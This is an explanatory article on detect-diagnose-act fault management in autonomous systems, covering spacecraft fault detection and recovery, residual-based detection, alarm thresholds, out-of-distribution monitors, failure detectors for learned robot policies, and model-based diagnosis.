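# Detect-diagnose-act frameworks for autonomous systems and their use in safety assurance

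## What the detect-diagnose-act loop is and where it comes from

Detect-diagnose-act is a way of organising how an automated system handles problems. One part of the system checks whether the rest is working. When it isn't, that part tries to find the cause and then responds, with anything from repeating a command to shutting the machine down. Spacecraft engineers have worked this way for decades, and the same approach is used in aircraft, robots, self-driving cars and ordinary software. The phrase describes a general pattern, not a published standard, and fields differ in what they call it and how many steps they divide it into.

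*Fault Management Metrics*, by Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues, lists possible causes for a satellite turning too slowly during a planned turn. A thruster valve may have stuck closed. Debris may be clogging a propellant line, or an isolation valve, which cuts off a branch of the plumbing, may have shut. Each of these has further possible causes, such as a mechanical defect, a power failure at the valve or a false command to close the valve.

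Detection shows only that the turn rate is lower than it should be during this manoeuvre, which could result from any cause on the list. Diagnosis narrows the list. For instance, if the valve has no power, debris is a much less likely explanation. Switching to another set of thrusters, the response in this example, would work for several of the possible causes even if no one knew which was real. Diagnosis is useful if the closed valve is upstream of both sets, because switching would do nothing, or if a false command shut the valve, because the same command might come again.

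The satellite is typical in having many possible causes of failure but few symptoms. Johnson and colleagues report more than 16,000 identified ways for something to fail on NASA's Space Launch System, a heavy rocket. These fall into about 1,300 scenarios that could lose the mission, which in turn fall into more than 100 cases that differ enough to need their own analysis. Engineers can design detectors and responses around these smaller sets, and the full list is needed mostly by people who must repair or redesign a part.

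In 2025, NASA's Psyche probe, on its way to a metal-rich asteroid, went through something close to the textbook case. According to NASA, on April 1 the probe detected that pressure in the line feeding xenon gas to its electric thrusters had dropped from 36 to about 26 pounds per square inch, and it shut the thrusters off as designed. It could coast until at least mid-June before its trajectory suffered, so engineers on Earth had weeks to look for the cause. In May NASA announced that a part inside a valve was obstructing the xenon and that the team had switched to an identical backup line. Full thrust resumed on June 16, by which time NASA was saying more cautiously that a valve "may have malfunctioned". The steps happened in the order detect, act, diagnose and act again, and the recovery worked even though the diagnosis was still uncertain.

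### The basic terms

NASA's *Fault Management Handbook* (2012), a draft guide for the agency's engineers, distinguishes between "fault" and "failure", which are used interchangeably in everyday speech. A failure is the "unacceptable performance of an intended function", and a fault is a cause of failure that lies inside the system. An anomaly is unexpected performance, whether or not it is harmful. In the satellite, the stuck valve is the fault, and the loss of the ability to turn at the required rate is the failure. An odd power reading that does the satellite no harm is only an anomaly. A cooler that runs out of coolant on schedule has failed, but this is not an anomaly because it was expected.

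Whether something is a cause or an effect depends on what is being explained, though, as the handbook shows with the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The investigators attributed the orbiter's breakup to a wing weakened by overheating. The wing overheated because foam from the external tank had punched a hole in its leading edge. The tank's designers, in turn, had to explain why the foam fell. Every diagnosis therefore stops at a chosen depth, and on board a spacecraft it only has to go deep enough to pick a response.

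A safe state is a condition in which the system can remain without unacceptable risk. Spacecraft engineers call moving into a safe state "safing", and NASA's design guideline *Fault Protection* describes it as a general-purpose response. The spacecraft typically suspends its science and works only to maintain a positive power supply and a radio link with Earth.

"Autonomous" is harder to define. The handbook distinguishes it from "automated", which describes a function performed by a machine instead of a person. Autonomy concerns where the authority to decide sits, and it has to be defined relative to a particular place. A spacecraft is autonomous from the ground to the extent that it makes decisions without the ground. If a computer in an unstaffed control room diagnoses a satellite overnight, the diagnosis is fully automated, but the satellite is no more autonomous. Roboticists tend to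 use the word more broadly. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) applies it to systems meant to run for long periods without human intervention while they perceive their surroundings and adapt to changes. "Semi-autonomous" has no comparably settled meaning. In ordinary use it describes a system that handles some stages itself and waits for people on others. This fits Psyche well, because the probe detected the pressure drop and made itself safe, and people did the rest.

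### A loop over a loop

A control loop measures something, compares the measurement with a target and corrects the difference. The satellite's attitude controller reads the turn rate, compares it with the rate the manoeuvre requires and fires thrusters to close the gap. This works well for small disturbances, but it assumes that the thrusters work. When the valve is stuck, the controller can only respond to a slow turn by commanding more thrust, which the thruster can't produce.

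This is why a second loop is needed. Johnson and colleagues describe fault management as a set of "meta-control loops", which determine whether the normal control functions are operating properly and, if not, return the system to a controllable state. The system may then pursue its original goal or a reduced one. A NASA presentation gives examples of both. If a processor fails, the fault management loop votes it out, and if propellant leaks, the loop closes valves. Normal control continues in both cases. If the rocket's structure begins to break up, normal control cannot be restored, so the loop starts an abort and the goal changes from reaching orbit to saving the crew.

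Detection and diagnosis estimate the system's state without changing it, while the act step consists of choosing and carrying out a response that changes that state.

Balaban, Johnson and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Rethinking System Health Management*, formalize the usual design. At time *t* the machine produces an observation *o*(*t*), a set of sensor readings. The ordinary controller uses *o*(*t*) to compute its next action. The same readings also go to a detection function *F*, which returns true or false. If *F*(*o*(*t*)) is true, diagnosis produces a list of fault descriptions *f*(*t*), each typically giving the component, how it failed, the fault's parameters and sometimes a probability. A response stage then selects an action from its own set and sends it either straight to the machine or to the ordinary controller as a recommendation. In the first case two controllers command the same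 machine, which causes much of the trouble with the design.

### Where the names come from

Human operators originally both ran the machine and watched it for trouble. According to Balaban and colleagues, simple automatic control then took over some of the running, while fault monitors and alarms made the watching easier. Automatic emergency responses came next, followed by automatic diagnosis, which in some cases included predictions of when a part would fail. Control and fault monitoring developed as separate disciplines and have largely stayed separate, which helps explain why the vocabulary is so confusing.

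Spacecraft engineers speak of fault detection, isolation and recovery. "Isolation" means locating the fault, and "recovery" includes deciding what to do about it. NASA acknowledges in its handbook that "failure detection, fault isolation and failure response" would be more accurate, but keeps the historical phrase because the accurate one is cumbersome. The agency's own term, fault management, is broader. It treats the decision as a separate function and adds failure prevention, the procedures and people on the ground, and model adjustment, in which engineers correct their model of the system as they learn how it behaves. It also covers older terms, including fault protection, health management, redundancy management and safing.

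Monitor-analyse-plan-execute comes from IBM's work in the early 2000s on self-managing computer systems. Its "analyse" step combines detection and diagnosis, planning is a separate step, and all four steps draw on a shared store of knowledge about the system. *The Inertial Measurement Unit Example* (Dubey, Mahadevan and Karsai, 2012) applies a variant closer to the spacecraft tradition, "monitor/detect/diagnose/mitigate", to the software of a motion-sensing unit. This variant separates gathering data from judging that something is wrong.

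Sense-understand-decide-act is the generic pattern in robotics. Troubitsyna and colleagues illustrate it with a self-driving car that detects a pedestrian and plans to slow down or brake. John Boyd, a US Air Force officer, developed observe-orient-decide-act to describe combat. His "orient" step means interpreting observations in light of experience, and his framework adds an opponent one has to outpace. Both loops describe ordinary control at least as much as fault management, since neither has a step for checking whether the car or the pilot's own aircraft is broken. They match detect-diagnose-act only when the system's own health is being observed.

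### Why engineers separate the stages

A stage with a defined input and output can have its own requirement and its own test. Engineers can require the detector to raise an alarm when the turn rate falls below a limit on three successive readings, and can check it against recorded data without firing a thruster. They can test the response by giving it an invented diagnosis. They can also assign each stage to either software or people, as on Psyche, where the pressure drop needed a quick automatic response but the valve problem needed patient investigation by people. Analysts can estimate how often each stage succeeds, and Johnson and colleagues combine such estimates into a measure of the whole loop.

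In real hardware, these steps often overlap. When three computers vote on every result and the majority overrules the third, a single operation detects the failure, locates it and masks it. Designers often choose responses years in advance, so that a given alarm triggers a given response without further deliberation. Sometimes the response also helps diagnose the fault. Johnson and colleagues describe a spacecraft with an actuator that does not move. The software switches to the backup actuator and waits, then to the backup control electronics, then to the backup computer, until something works.

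Separating detection, diagnosis and action adds delay. Sensors lag, data takes time to travel, the software waits for repeated readings before confirming an alarm, and the response takes time to work. The handbook describes a race between the total delay and the spread of the damage. If a rocket is about to explode, the escape motor has to ignite early enough to carry the crew capsule clear of the debris, so even a perfect diagnosis is useless if it arrives too late for that.

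Errors also travel down the chain. If diagnosis blames the wrong component, the response may retire a healthy one while the real failure goes on spreading. The loss of Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray observatory that broke up in orbit on March 26, 2016, less than six weeks after launch, shows how far a small error can go. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), by Japan's space agency, reconstructs the sequence with the help of simulations:

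1. After a planned turn, the satellite's estimate of the error in its own rotation sensor stayed at 21.7 degrees an hour, far too high. The likely reason is that corrections from the star tracker, which works out orientation from the positions of stars, did not come through.
2. The control software concluded that the satellite was rotating when it was not. It used a reaction wheel, a motor-driven flywheel, to stop the imaginary rotation, and so created a real one.
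3. The magnetic devices that normally relieve the wheels of momentum could not work properly in the wrong attitude, and momentum built up.
4. The software judged that the situation was critical and switched to a safe hold mode that uses thrusters. The thruster control settings were wrong, and the firing probably sped up the rotation until the solar panels and other parts broke away.

JAXA estimates that about six and a half hours passed between the first attitude anomaly and the breakup. The original error arose in the normal control loop, so the failure was not purely a case of a wrong diagnosis leading to a wrong response. But each step relied on the previous step's output being correct. The software used an attitude it had calculated without the sun sensor, whose independent reading might have exposed the error.

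Connecting the two controllers creates further work. NASA's *Flight Software Complexity* (2009), a study of why spacecraft software had become so hard to build, found that the traditional design adds separate fault protection to a sequencer, a program that issues planned commands in order without checking their results. Both mechanisms need the same definition of success, and engineers have to build an interface that gives each one control at the right moment and keeps them from interfering with each other. In a paper attached to the study, Robert Rasmussen of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory argued that fault protection should be an integral part of one unified control system. A probe in unfamiliar terrain has to cope with random obstacles in much the same way as with random faults, so the case for a separate mechanism weakens as missions get more ambitious. A 2025 poster from the same laboratory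 calls the current fault protection architecture unsustainable as demand for autonomy grows.

Balaban and colleagues make a similar case with a numerical example, in which the right response for a component is wrong for the mission. Their imaginary lunar rover has 500 watt-hours in a battery that holds 1,500, and 12 hours of sunlight left. It must drive for four hours, do two hours of science, which has an even chance of needing a repeat, and drive four more hours to the next charging point. A separate health manager follows its rule of restoring the battery to full, which takes four hours. If the science then needs repeating, the rover makes its last drive in the dark with a heater running and falls 300 watt-hours short. A planner that considers the battery and mission together skips the recharge and, even if the science is repeated, arrives with 300 watt-hours to spare. The example was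 constructed to make the point, and a part-empty battery is hardly a fault in the usual sense, but the mechanism is believable.

Even so, Balaban and colleagues would leave emergency response outside the merger. It is narrow enough for engineers to work out and verify in advance, whereas it is hard to guarantee the behavior of a planner that weighs everything at once, usually by approximation. A separate emergency system can also take over when the main one fails to find an answer in time. The emergency system must itself work, though, and Hitomi's safe hold mode, for example, had the wrong thruster settings.

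## Detecting that something is wrong

Detection compares what a system does with what it would do if it were healthy. For a satellite in a planned turn, engineers can calculate the healthy behaviour from physics, since a known thrust should produce a known turn rate. For a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images, nobody can write down an equation for the right answer, so engineers have to rely on indirect signs of trouble. Methods that start from an equation are older and better understood than those that rely on indirect signs.

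### From measurements to an alarm

Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems*, a survey of the field, use a very simple system as their example:

*dy/dt* + *y* = *u*

Here *u* is the command, *y* is the measured output and *dy/dt* is the rate at which the output changes. The equation could describe a small heater, where *u* is the requested temperature and *y* is the temperature the sensor reports, both measured relative to room temperature. If the command jumps from 0 to 10, the temperature climbs quickly, then more slowly, and settles at 10.

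Moving everything to one side gives the residual, a signal that stays near zero while the system is healthy:

*r* = *dy/dt* + *y* − *u*

The monitoring software has access to the command and the sensor readings. It estimates the rate of change from successive readings and calculates *r*. The invented numbers below show the result for a healthy heater when the command is 10 and time is measured in minutes.

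| Situation | *y* | *dy/dt* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy sensor, one minute after the command | 6.3 | 3.7 | 0 |
| Healthy sensor, temperature settled | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor reads 2 too high, temperature settled | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Sensor froze one minute after the command | 6.3 | 0 | −3.7 |
| Sensor froze after the temperature settled | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the residual stays at zero because the equation accounts for the time the heater needs to warm up. A simpler check that compared the reading with the command would raise an alarm during every warm-up, because 6.3 is far from 10.

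In the last row, the sensor is broken but the residual is still zero. The fault becomes visible only when the command changes. At a command of 12, the residual immediately drops to −2. Engineers can deliberately vary the command to expose hidden faults, a method called active diagnosis. Sheikhi and colleagues describe it as promising but underexplored, partly because calculating the best test command is often intractable.

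A residual has to meet two requirements. Without a fault, it must be zero for every command and every disturbance. With a fault, it must differ from zero, again whatever the command and the disturbance. A disturbance is an outside influence that is not a fault, such as a draught from an open window. If *f* stands for the fault and *d* for the disturbance, and noise is left aside, the requirements are:

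- *r*(*f* = 0, *d*, *u*) = 0 for all *d* and *u*
- *r*(*f* ≠ 0, *d*, *u*) is not always zero, for any *d* and *u*

The heater's residual fails the first requirement because a draught that removes heat would push it below zero. A second sensor can solve this. If a draught lowers the settled temperature by *d* at the first sensor and by 2*d* at the second, which is nearer the window, the readings are *y*₁ = *u* − *d* and *y*₂ = *u* − 2*d*. The combination 2*y*₁ − *y*₂ − *u* is then zero for any draught, but equals 2 if the first sensor reads 1 too high.

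Cancelling out the effect of a draught also hides any fault that lowers the two readings in the same ratio, and no other combination of these signals would reveal it. Sheikhi and colleagues use matrices to state the general condition, which is that a fault is detectable only if disturbances and unmeasured internal states could not have produced the same readings. Undetectable faults limit a monitor's coverage, the share of possible failures it could in principle detect.

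### Choosing the threshold

A nonzero residual doesn't prove a fault, because real sensors are noisy and real models are approximate. A computer also can't calculate an exact rate of change from live readings, so practical designs add a filter, which makes the residual take time to settle to zero even in a healthy system. The software therefore reduces the recent residual to a single number, such as its average size, and raises an alarm only when that number exceeds a threshold.

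Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Suppose noise scatters the heater's residual around its true value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the fault to catch is the sensor that reads 2 too high. If the software tests the size of each residual separately, the outcomes are as follows.

| Threshold | Healthy readings that cross it | Faulty readings that cross it |
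|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.6% | 98% |
| 1.5 | 0.27% | 84% |
| 2.0 | 0.006% | 50% |

A persistence check, in which the software raises the alarm only after several successive readings cross the threshold, improves on all three settings. With a threshold of 1.0 and three readings required, the false-alarm rate falls from 4.6% to about 0.01%, while 93% of sets of three faulty readings still trigger an alarm.

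Waiting for two further readings delays detection, which may matter if the damage spreads quickly. The calculation also assumes that errors in successive readings are independent. A draught or a flaw in the model can distort many readings in a row, so the real gain is usually smaller than calculated. An intermittent fault, such as a loose connector, may never last long enough to be detected.

The other way to improve the trade-off is to build a better residual. Sheikhi and colleagues describe one method that uses recordings of the real system, or of a detailed simulator, running without faults. Any residual in those recordings must come from noise and model error. An optimizer then searches for the residual that responds least to noise and model error while keeping a minimum sensitivity to faults. How well this works depends on how well the recordings represent the conditions the system will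 meet later.

### Why most alarms can be false

Because faults are rare, even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor examines a system in short time windows, and 1 window in 10,000 contains a fault. If the monitor raises an alarm in 99% of the windows with a fault and 1% of the windows without one, only about 1% of its alarms will correspond to a fault.

In a million windows, 100 contain a fault, and 99 of these trigger an alarm. The other 999,900 are healthy, and 1% of them, or 9,999, trigger an alarm as well. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are right, or about 1 in 100. In general, if *p* is the share of windows with a fault, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is right is:

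*pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only one correct alarm. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help far more, but the rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000 before half the alarms were correct. Adding a second check of the same quality would achieve roughly the same result, provided its errors were independent of the first monitor's.

How useful such a monitor is depends on how the system responds to an alarm. If each window lasts one second, the monitor raises about 36 false alarms an hour. Software that only repeats a measurement after each alarm could tolerate this, but a car that stopped each time would be undrivable.

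### Components without an equation

Some safety rules for robots are simple. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mobile factory platform that compares its braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. Distance alone is not enough for a car that should stop for pedestrians but only slow down for moving vehicles, because the car must also distinguish between the two. The camera image contains that information, but no rule about pixel values can extract it, so the car depends on a trained network. The monitor has to judge whether that network can be trusted at any given moment.

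When no equation describes how a learned component should behave, the most common substitute is its training data. Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike that data, because engineers have evidence of good performance only on familiar inputs.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, relate out-of-distribution data to the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which a system was designed. If a traffic-sign detector is in a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside its design domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training data may include too few examples for the detector to learn it. They also use "out-of-distribution" for signs that were in the training data but that the network failed to learn, so their use of the term covers more than unfamiliar data.

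Inputs can also differ from the training data in different ways. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct output for each input stays the same, as when a network trained on daylight images is used at night. In a semantic shift, the categories themselves change, for instance because a new kind of road sign appears. The two shifts may call for different responses. A backup camera could help if a sign is blurred, but the network has no correct label for a kind of sign it wasn't trained on.

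The main techniques differ in what they measure.

**Distance from familiar data.** A network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, before it gives an answer. Engineers can record the features of the training images and measure how far a new image's features are from them. The Mahalanobis distance measures this relative to the spread of the training features. For features *x*, with training average *μ* and covariance matrix *Σ*, it is √((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹(*x* − *μ*)). With a single feature, this is the number of standard deviations from the average. If brightness averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10, an image with a brightness of 40 has a distance of 6.

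**Reconstruction error.** An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. One trained only on familiar images tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so the size of the error serves as the alarm signal. Ferreira and colleagues point out that two networks trained on the same images may learn different features, so the autoencoder may raise an alarm on images that the network it protects handles well, or miss images that the network handles badly.

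A classifier usually gives a probability for each category, and a low probability for the top category can count as a warning. This check takes almost no computation, but networks are often highly confident when they are wrong. Researchers have proposed many scores that try to correct for this overconfidence. One comparison that Hodge and colleagues cite found that no score was best across all datasets and models, but that the uncorrected top probability did best overall.

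Several networks can process the same image, or one network can process it several times with random parts of the network switched off. If the answers differ, the image is probably a hard one. The repeated runs take time and computing power, and Hodge and colleagues consider these methods insufficient for most safety-critical uses during operation.

**Cross-checks.** A detected object should not disappear and reappear between video frames, and the outline of a road in a camera image should match the shape measured by laser. These checks most resemble the heater's residual because they rely on a known physical relation. They work for position and shape but can't determine whether a sign means "stop" or "yield".

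The published evidence does not show which monitor works best. Ferreira and colleagues found that studies evaluate their monitors differently and reach conflicting results. In an earlier experiment by the same group, several methods performed unsatisfactorily despite good results in the papers that introduced them.

### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs that differ from the training data. Even a perfect one can fail to protect a system, because the system can also make errors on familiar inputs. When Ferreira and colleagues wrote their survey, the best classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, was right about 91% of the time. The test photographs come from the same distribution as the training photographs, so a perfect detector would not have flagged any of the photographs the classifier got wrong.

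A network may label a pedestrian correctly even in unusual fog. Ferreira and colleagues therefore want researchers to test monitors on whether they detect wrong predictions rather than unfamiliar images. Researchers can keep the same test images and change only which ones should trigger an alarm. Confidence scores, which detect unfamiliar images well, appear to do worse on this harder test.

A wrong output is not always dangerous. Mistaking a tree for a street lamp may leave the car's path unchanged, while missing a pedestrian may kill someone. Hodge and colleagues criticize papers that treat "in distribution" as a synonym for "safe" and report a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. They note that a system that performs correctly 99% of the time can still cause serious accidents in the remaining 1%.

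Unusual inputs matter because engineers collect safety evidence for a stated set of conditions. Outside those conditions the evidence no longer applies, even if the system copes. An out-of-distribution alarm is therefore best read as a warning that the evidence may not cover the present situation. It is a weaker predictor that something is about to go wrong.

Even that warning can be hard to produce. Two objects with very different meanings can be almost alike in shape and texture, so their features lie close together. Detectors tuned to notice such small differences also tend to react to harmless noise. Hodge and colleagues describe this as a dilemma between sensitivity and robustness. It is the same threshold trade-off as before, except that here nobody has a model of the noise.

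### Monitors for learned robot policies

A learned robot policy is a neural network that turns camera images, and often a written instruction, into movements. Its failures usually develop over many steps, and each image and movement may look normal on its own. For example, a gripper closes slightly too early, the cup slips, and the arm carries on with an empty gripper.

Sentinel, a monitor that Agia (2026) describes in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, uses two detectors for two patterns of failure. The first is erratic behaviour. Many policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the beginning and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. If a policy plans 16 movements and carries out 8, the last 8 of the old plan cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one. When the robot is doing well, the two plans should agree where they overlap.

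A single pair of plans can differ for innocent reasons, because these policies choose at random among several good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. Sentinel therefore draws many plans at each step and measures the statistical distance *D* between the old and new sets over the shared period. It adds these distances up as the task proceeds:

*η* = *D*₁ + *D*₂ + … + *D*ₙ

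The system raises an alarm when *η* exceeds a threshold. Agia set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the totals from successful calibration runs, 50 per simulated task and 10 for the real robot. This limits the false-alarm rate to about 5%, but only for successful runs under the same conditions as the calibration runs. It gives no guarantee about missed failures, because the calibration runs include no failures.

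A robot can also fail without behaving erratically, for instance by stalling or by placing an object in the wrong spot. Its successive plans then agree, so the consistency check misses the failure. For these cases, Sentinel sends the video so far to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. The prompt includes the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and the model classifies the robot as on course or failing. In Agia's tests, GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to reply, which is acceptable for a stalled robot but too slow for one about to hit something.

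One experiment shows the difference between novelty and failure. Two simulated robots had to close a box that differed in size from those used in training, and they still succeeded in 41% of the runs. Three detectors that measured the novelty of the images raised an alarm in every run, including the successful ones. The consistency check detected 99% of the failures and raised no alarm in 93% of the successful runs.

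On tasks where the robots mostly failed without erratic behavior, the consistency check alone detected 44% of the failures, and the two detectors together detected 93%. When a real robot pushed a chair under a table, using both detectors caught all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs. Twenty runs are too few to estimate either rate precisely.

The consistency check has performed worse in later tests. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, tested it on vision-language-action models, large policies that follow written instructions. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing gives 0.5, and the check scored between 0.49 and 0.67. Agia had tested policies trained for one task each, and Park and colleagues used the check without the vision-language model it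 was paired with, so it would have missed failures in which the policy's plans stayed consistent. Still, the results suggest that consistency between plans is a much weaker signal for these larger policies.

Park and colleagues instead trained a small network on the policy's internal features from both successful and failed runs. They labelled only whether each run succeeded, not when it went wrong. Labelling every step of a failed run as a failure would be misleading, because a robot that drops a carrot at the end may have picked it up correctly. One training rule requires the highest warning score in a failed run to exceed the highest score in a successful one. A second rule finds the sharpest jump in the score and requires the average score after it to be higher than the average before. The network thus learns roughly when failures begin.

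On a real robot arm, this monitor reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91 to 0.97, including on tasks that were not in its training data. In simulation, its scores on unfamiliar tasks ranged from 0.71 to 0.89. Detectors of unusual inputs often did worse when the task changed. With one policy, for example, the Mahalanobis distance detector's score fell from 0.67 on familiar tasks to 0.51 on new ones, hardly better than guessing.

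The monitor also beat a vision-language model by 0.84 to 0.71 and took a thousandth of a second per step instead of 2.3 seconds. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the vision-language model, because a single "failure" verdict at any point marked the whole run as a failure. The new monitor must also be trained on recorded failures, which are easy to collect for a robot arm on a table but much harder to collect for a car.

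All of these monitors evaluate what has already happened or what the policy is planning now. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) aims to evaluate a movement by its likely result. The authors first train a detector that scores the current camera image for signs of failure. A second network uses the current image features and the proposed movements to predict the features a moment later. The detector then scores these predicted features, and a high score for either the current image or the prediction triggers an alarm before the robot moves.

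Balanced accuracy averaged 0.80 both in simulation and on three real tasks: folding cloth, stacking plates and picking up cubes. When Liu and colleagues retrained the predictor with the proposed movements blanked out, its accuracy in one simulated setting fell from 0.76 to 0.60. The policy took 67 milliseconds to run, and looking ahead added about 14. Sentinel's consistency check, which has to draw many plans, took 224 milliseconds in total and scored between 0.51 and 0.72 across the simulated and real tests.

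### How well vision-language models judge success

Researchers also use vision-language models to judge, after an attempt, whether a robot succeeded. They may use these judgments to select training data, rank policies or decide whether the robot should try again, and they often treat them as correct. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tests how reliable the judgments are, using 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, including 1,176 failures. Three quarters of the failures happened naturally, which matters because a detector can score well on staged failures by recognizing traces of the staging.

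The best of 13 detectors, Gemini 3 Flash, reached an average balanced accuracy of 0.77, or roughly one wrong verdict in four. The five models built specifically to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest, and two of them classified almost everything as a failure. The test did not include the strongest models available in late 2026, so 0.77 is not an upper limit for the approach.

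The results depended heavily on how easy it was to see whether a task had succeeded. When success meant visibly moving an object to the right place, the best models were right most of the time, scoring up to 0.95 on one source. On assembly tasks, where a peg might stop just short of its hole, no model scored above 0.60. This fits Sentinel's good result with the chair, a large object whose final position is easy to see in the video.

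When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to answer "success". In a set of 30 recordings that all showed failures, Gemini 3 Flash recognized only 40%. This is the worse kind of error for a monitor, because a missed failure triggers no response. More reasoning did not remove the bias, and wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning. Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning of only one model, Gemma-4-31B, so the explanation may not hold for the others.

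Gemini 3 Flash's average score rose slightly, by about 2.3 points, when it first marked the part of the image that would settle the question and then judged a cropped version. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. A majority vote of the three best models gained about as much at three times the cost. Several of the sources also recorded forces or sound, which might be better than any image for telling whether a peg is seated, but FailBench tested only the images.

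All these scores make the monitors look better than they would in service, where failures should be rarer. The policies that Park and Liu's groups monitored failed in roughly 16% to 60% of their runs. If a robot fails in half its runs, a monitor that detects 80% of failures and raises a false alarm in 20% of successful runs will be right in 80% of its alarms. If the robot fails in only 1 run in 100, the same monitor will be right in only about 1 alarm in 26. Its balanced accuracy is 0.80 in both cases, because that measure gives failures and successes equal weight however rare failures are.

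## Diagnosing the cause

An alarm usually has several possible causes. If a heater's temperature reading is too low, the heater may be weak or the sensor may be wrong, and replacing the sensor helps only in the second case. Sheikhi and colleagues distinguish isolation, which locates the fault, from estimation, which determines its size and how it develops. If the sensor were at fault, isolation would identify it and estimation would show that it reads 2 degrees low.

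### Patterns of residuals

A single residual can reveal a fault but seldom locates it. Several residuals can, if they depend on different parts, because a fault then disturbs some of them and leaves others at zero. Suppose the heater has two sensors side by side, with readings *y*₁ and *y*₂, and there are no draughts. Once the temperature has settled, both readings should equal the command *u*, which gives three residuals:

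- *r*₁ = *y*₁ − *u*
- *r*₂ = *y*₂ − *u*
- *r*₃ = *y*₁ − *y*₂

| Fault | *r*₁ | *r*₂ | *r*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 reads wrongly | alarm | zero | alarm |
| Sensor 2 reads wrongly | zero | alarm | alarm |
| Heating element is worn | alarm | alarm | zero |
| Supply voltage is low | alarm | alarm | zero |

Each row is a fault signature. *A Guide to Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, by the industrial-plant consultancy Greg Stanley and Associates, describes the usual procedure, in which software compares observed symptoms with the stored signatures and picks the best match.

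The last two rows are identical. A worn element and a low voltage both leave the heater too cool while the sensors agree with each other, so the software can never use these three residuals to tell the two faults apart, however long it waits. Adding a voltmeter would distinguish them. Such ambiguity depends on which sensors the designers fit, and they can identify it from the design before building anything. They may also decide to accept it if both faults call for the same response.

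Noise makes the signatures even harder to tell apart. Because *r*₃ combines the noise of two sensors, it needs a higher threshold than the other two, and a small error in sensor 1 may trigger *r*₁ alone. That pattern is not in the table. It differs by one entry from both the signature of a faulty sensor 1 and that of a worn element, so choosing the nearest match cannot distinguish the two faults.

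The table also assumes that only one thing is wrong. If both sensors read 2 degrees too low, *r*₁ and *r*₂ trigger alarms and *r*₃ stays at zero, as they do when the element is worn. According to Greg Stanley and Associates, large operations such as refineries usually have several unsolved problems at once, and methods that assume a single fault would be nearly useless there without workarounds. Adding a row for every pair of faults soon becomes impractical, since 100 faults form 4,950 pairs.

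### Reasoning from a model of the parts

A fault table can list only faults that someone has thought of. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) instead starts from a description of how each part behaves when it works and how the parts connect. Any part that does not behave as described counts as abnormal, whatever the cause.

Suppose a power supply, A, feeds two lamps, B and C. In the description, a working supply delivers voltage, and a working lamp lights up when it has voltage. Both lamps are dark.

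Lamp B is dark, but it would be lit if it and the supply, A, were both working, so at least one of them is faulty. Reiter calls {A, B} a conflict set, meaning a set of parts that cannot all be working given the observations. Lamp C is also dark, which gives a second conflict set, {A, C}.

A diagnosis has to account for both conflicts, so it must include at least one part from each. It must also be minimal, meaning that removing any part would leave a conflict unexplained.

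| Parts assumed faulty | Explains {A, B} | Explains {A, C} | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | diagnosis |
| B | yes | no | lamp C should be lit |
| C | no | yes | lamp B should be lit |
| B and C | yes | yes | diagnosis |
| A and B | yes | yes | not minimal, since A is enough |

The diagnoses are therefore {A} and {B, C}, so either the supply is dead or both lamps are broken. Mathematicians call such sets minimal hitting sets, and Reiter proved that a system's diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its conflict sets.

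Logic alone isn't enough to tell whether the lamps are dark because the supply is dead or because both lamps are broken. Reiter points out that people judge single faults more likely because they expect parts to fail independently. If each part independently has a 1% chance of being broken, and a dead supply or broken lamp always leaves the affected lamps dark, a dead supply with two good lamps is 99 times as likely as a good supply with two broken lamps. But independence is an assumption, and a voltage surge that burns out both lamps at once would violate it.

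Correct readings are also evidence about where a fault lies. De Kleer and Williams (1987) independently developed much the same theory in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* and illustrated it with a small arithmetic circuit. Three multipliers should each produce 6. One adder sums the outputs of multipliers 1 and 2, and another sums those of multipliers 2 and 3, so both totals should be 12. The first total is measured as 10 and the second as 12.

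The wrong total means that adder 1, multiplier 1 and multiplier 2 cannot all be working. The correct total rules out a fault in multiplier 2 alone. An output of 4 from multiplier 2 would explain the wrong total of 10, but that output also feeds adder 2, whose total would then be 10 as well. Multiplier 2 can therefore be the cause only if a second fault, in adder 2 or multiplier 3, cancels its error. This leaves two single-fault explanations, adder 1 and multiplier 1, and two double-fault explanations.

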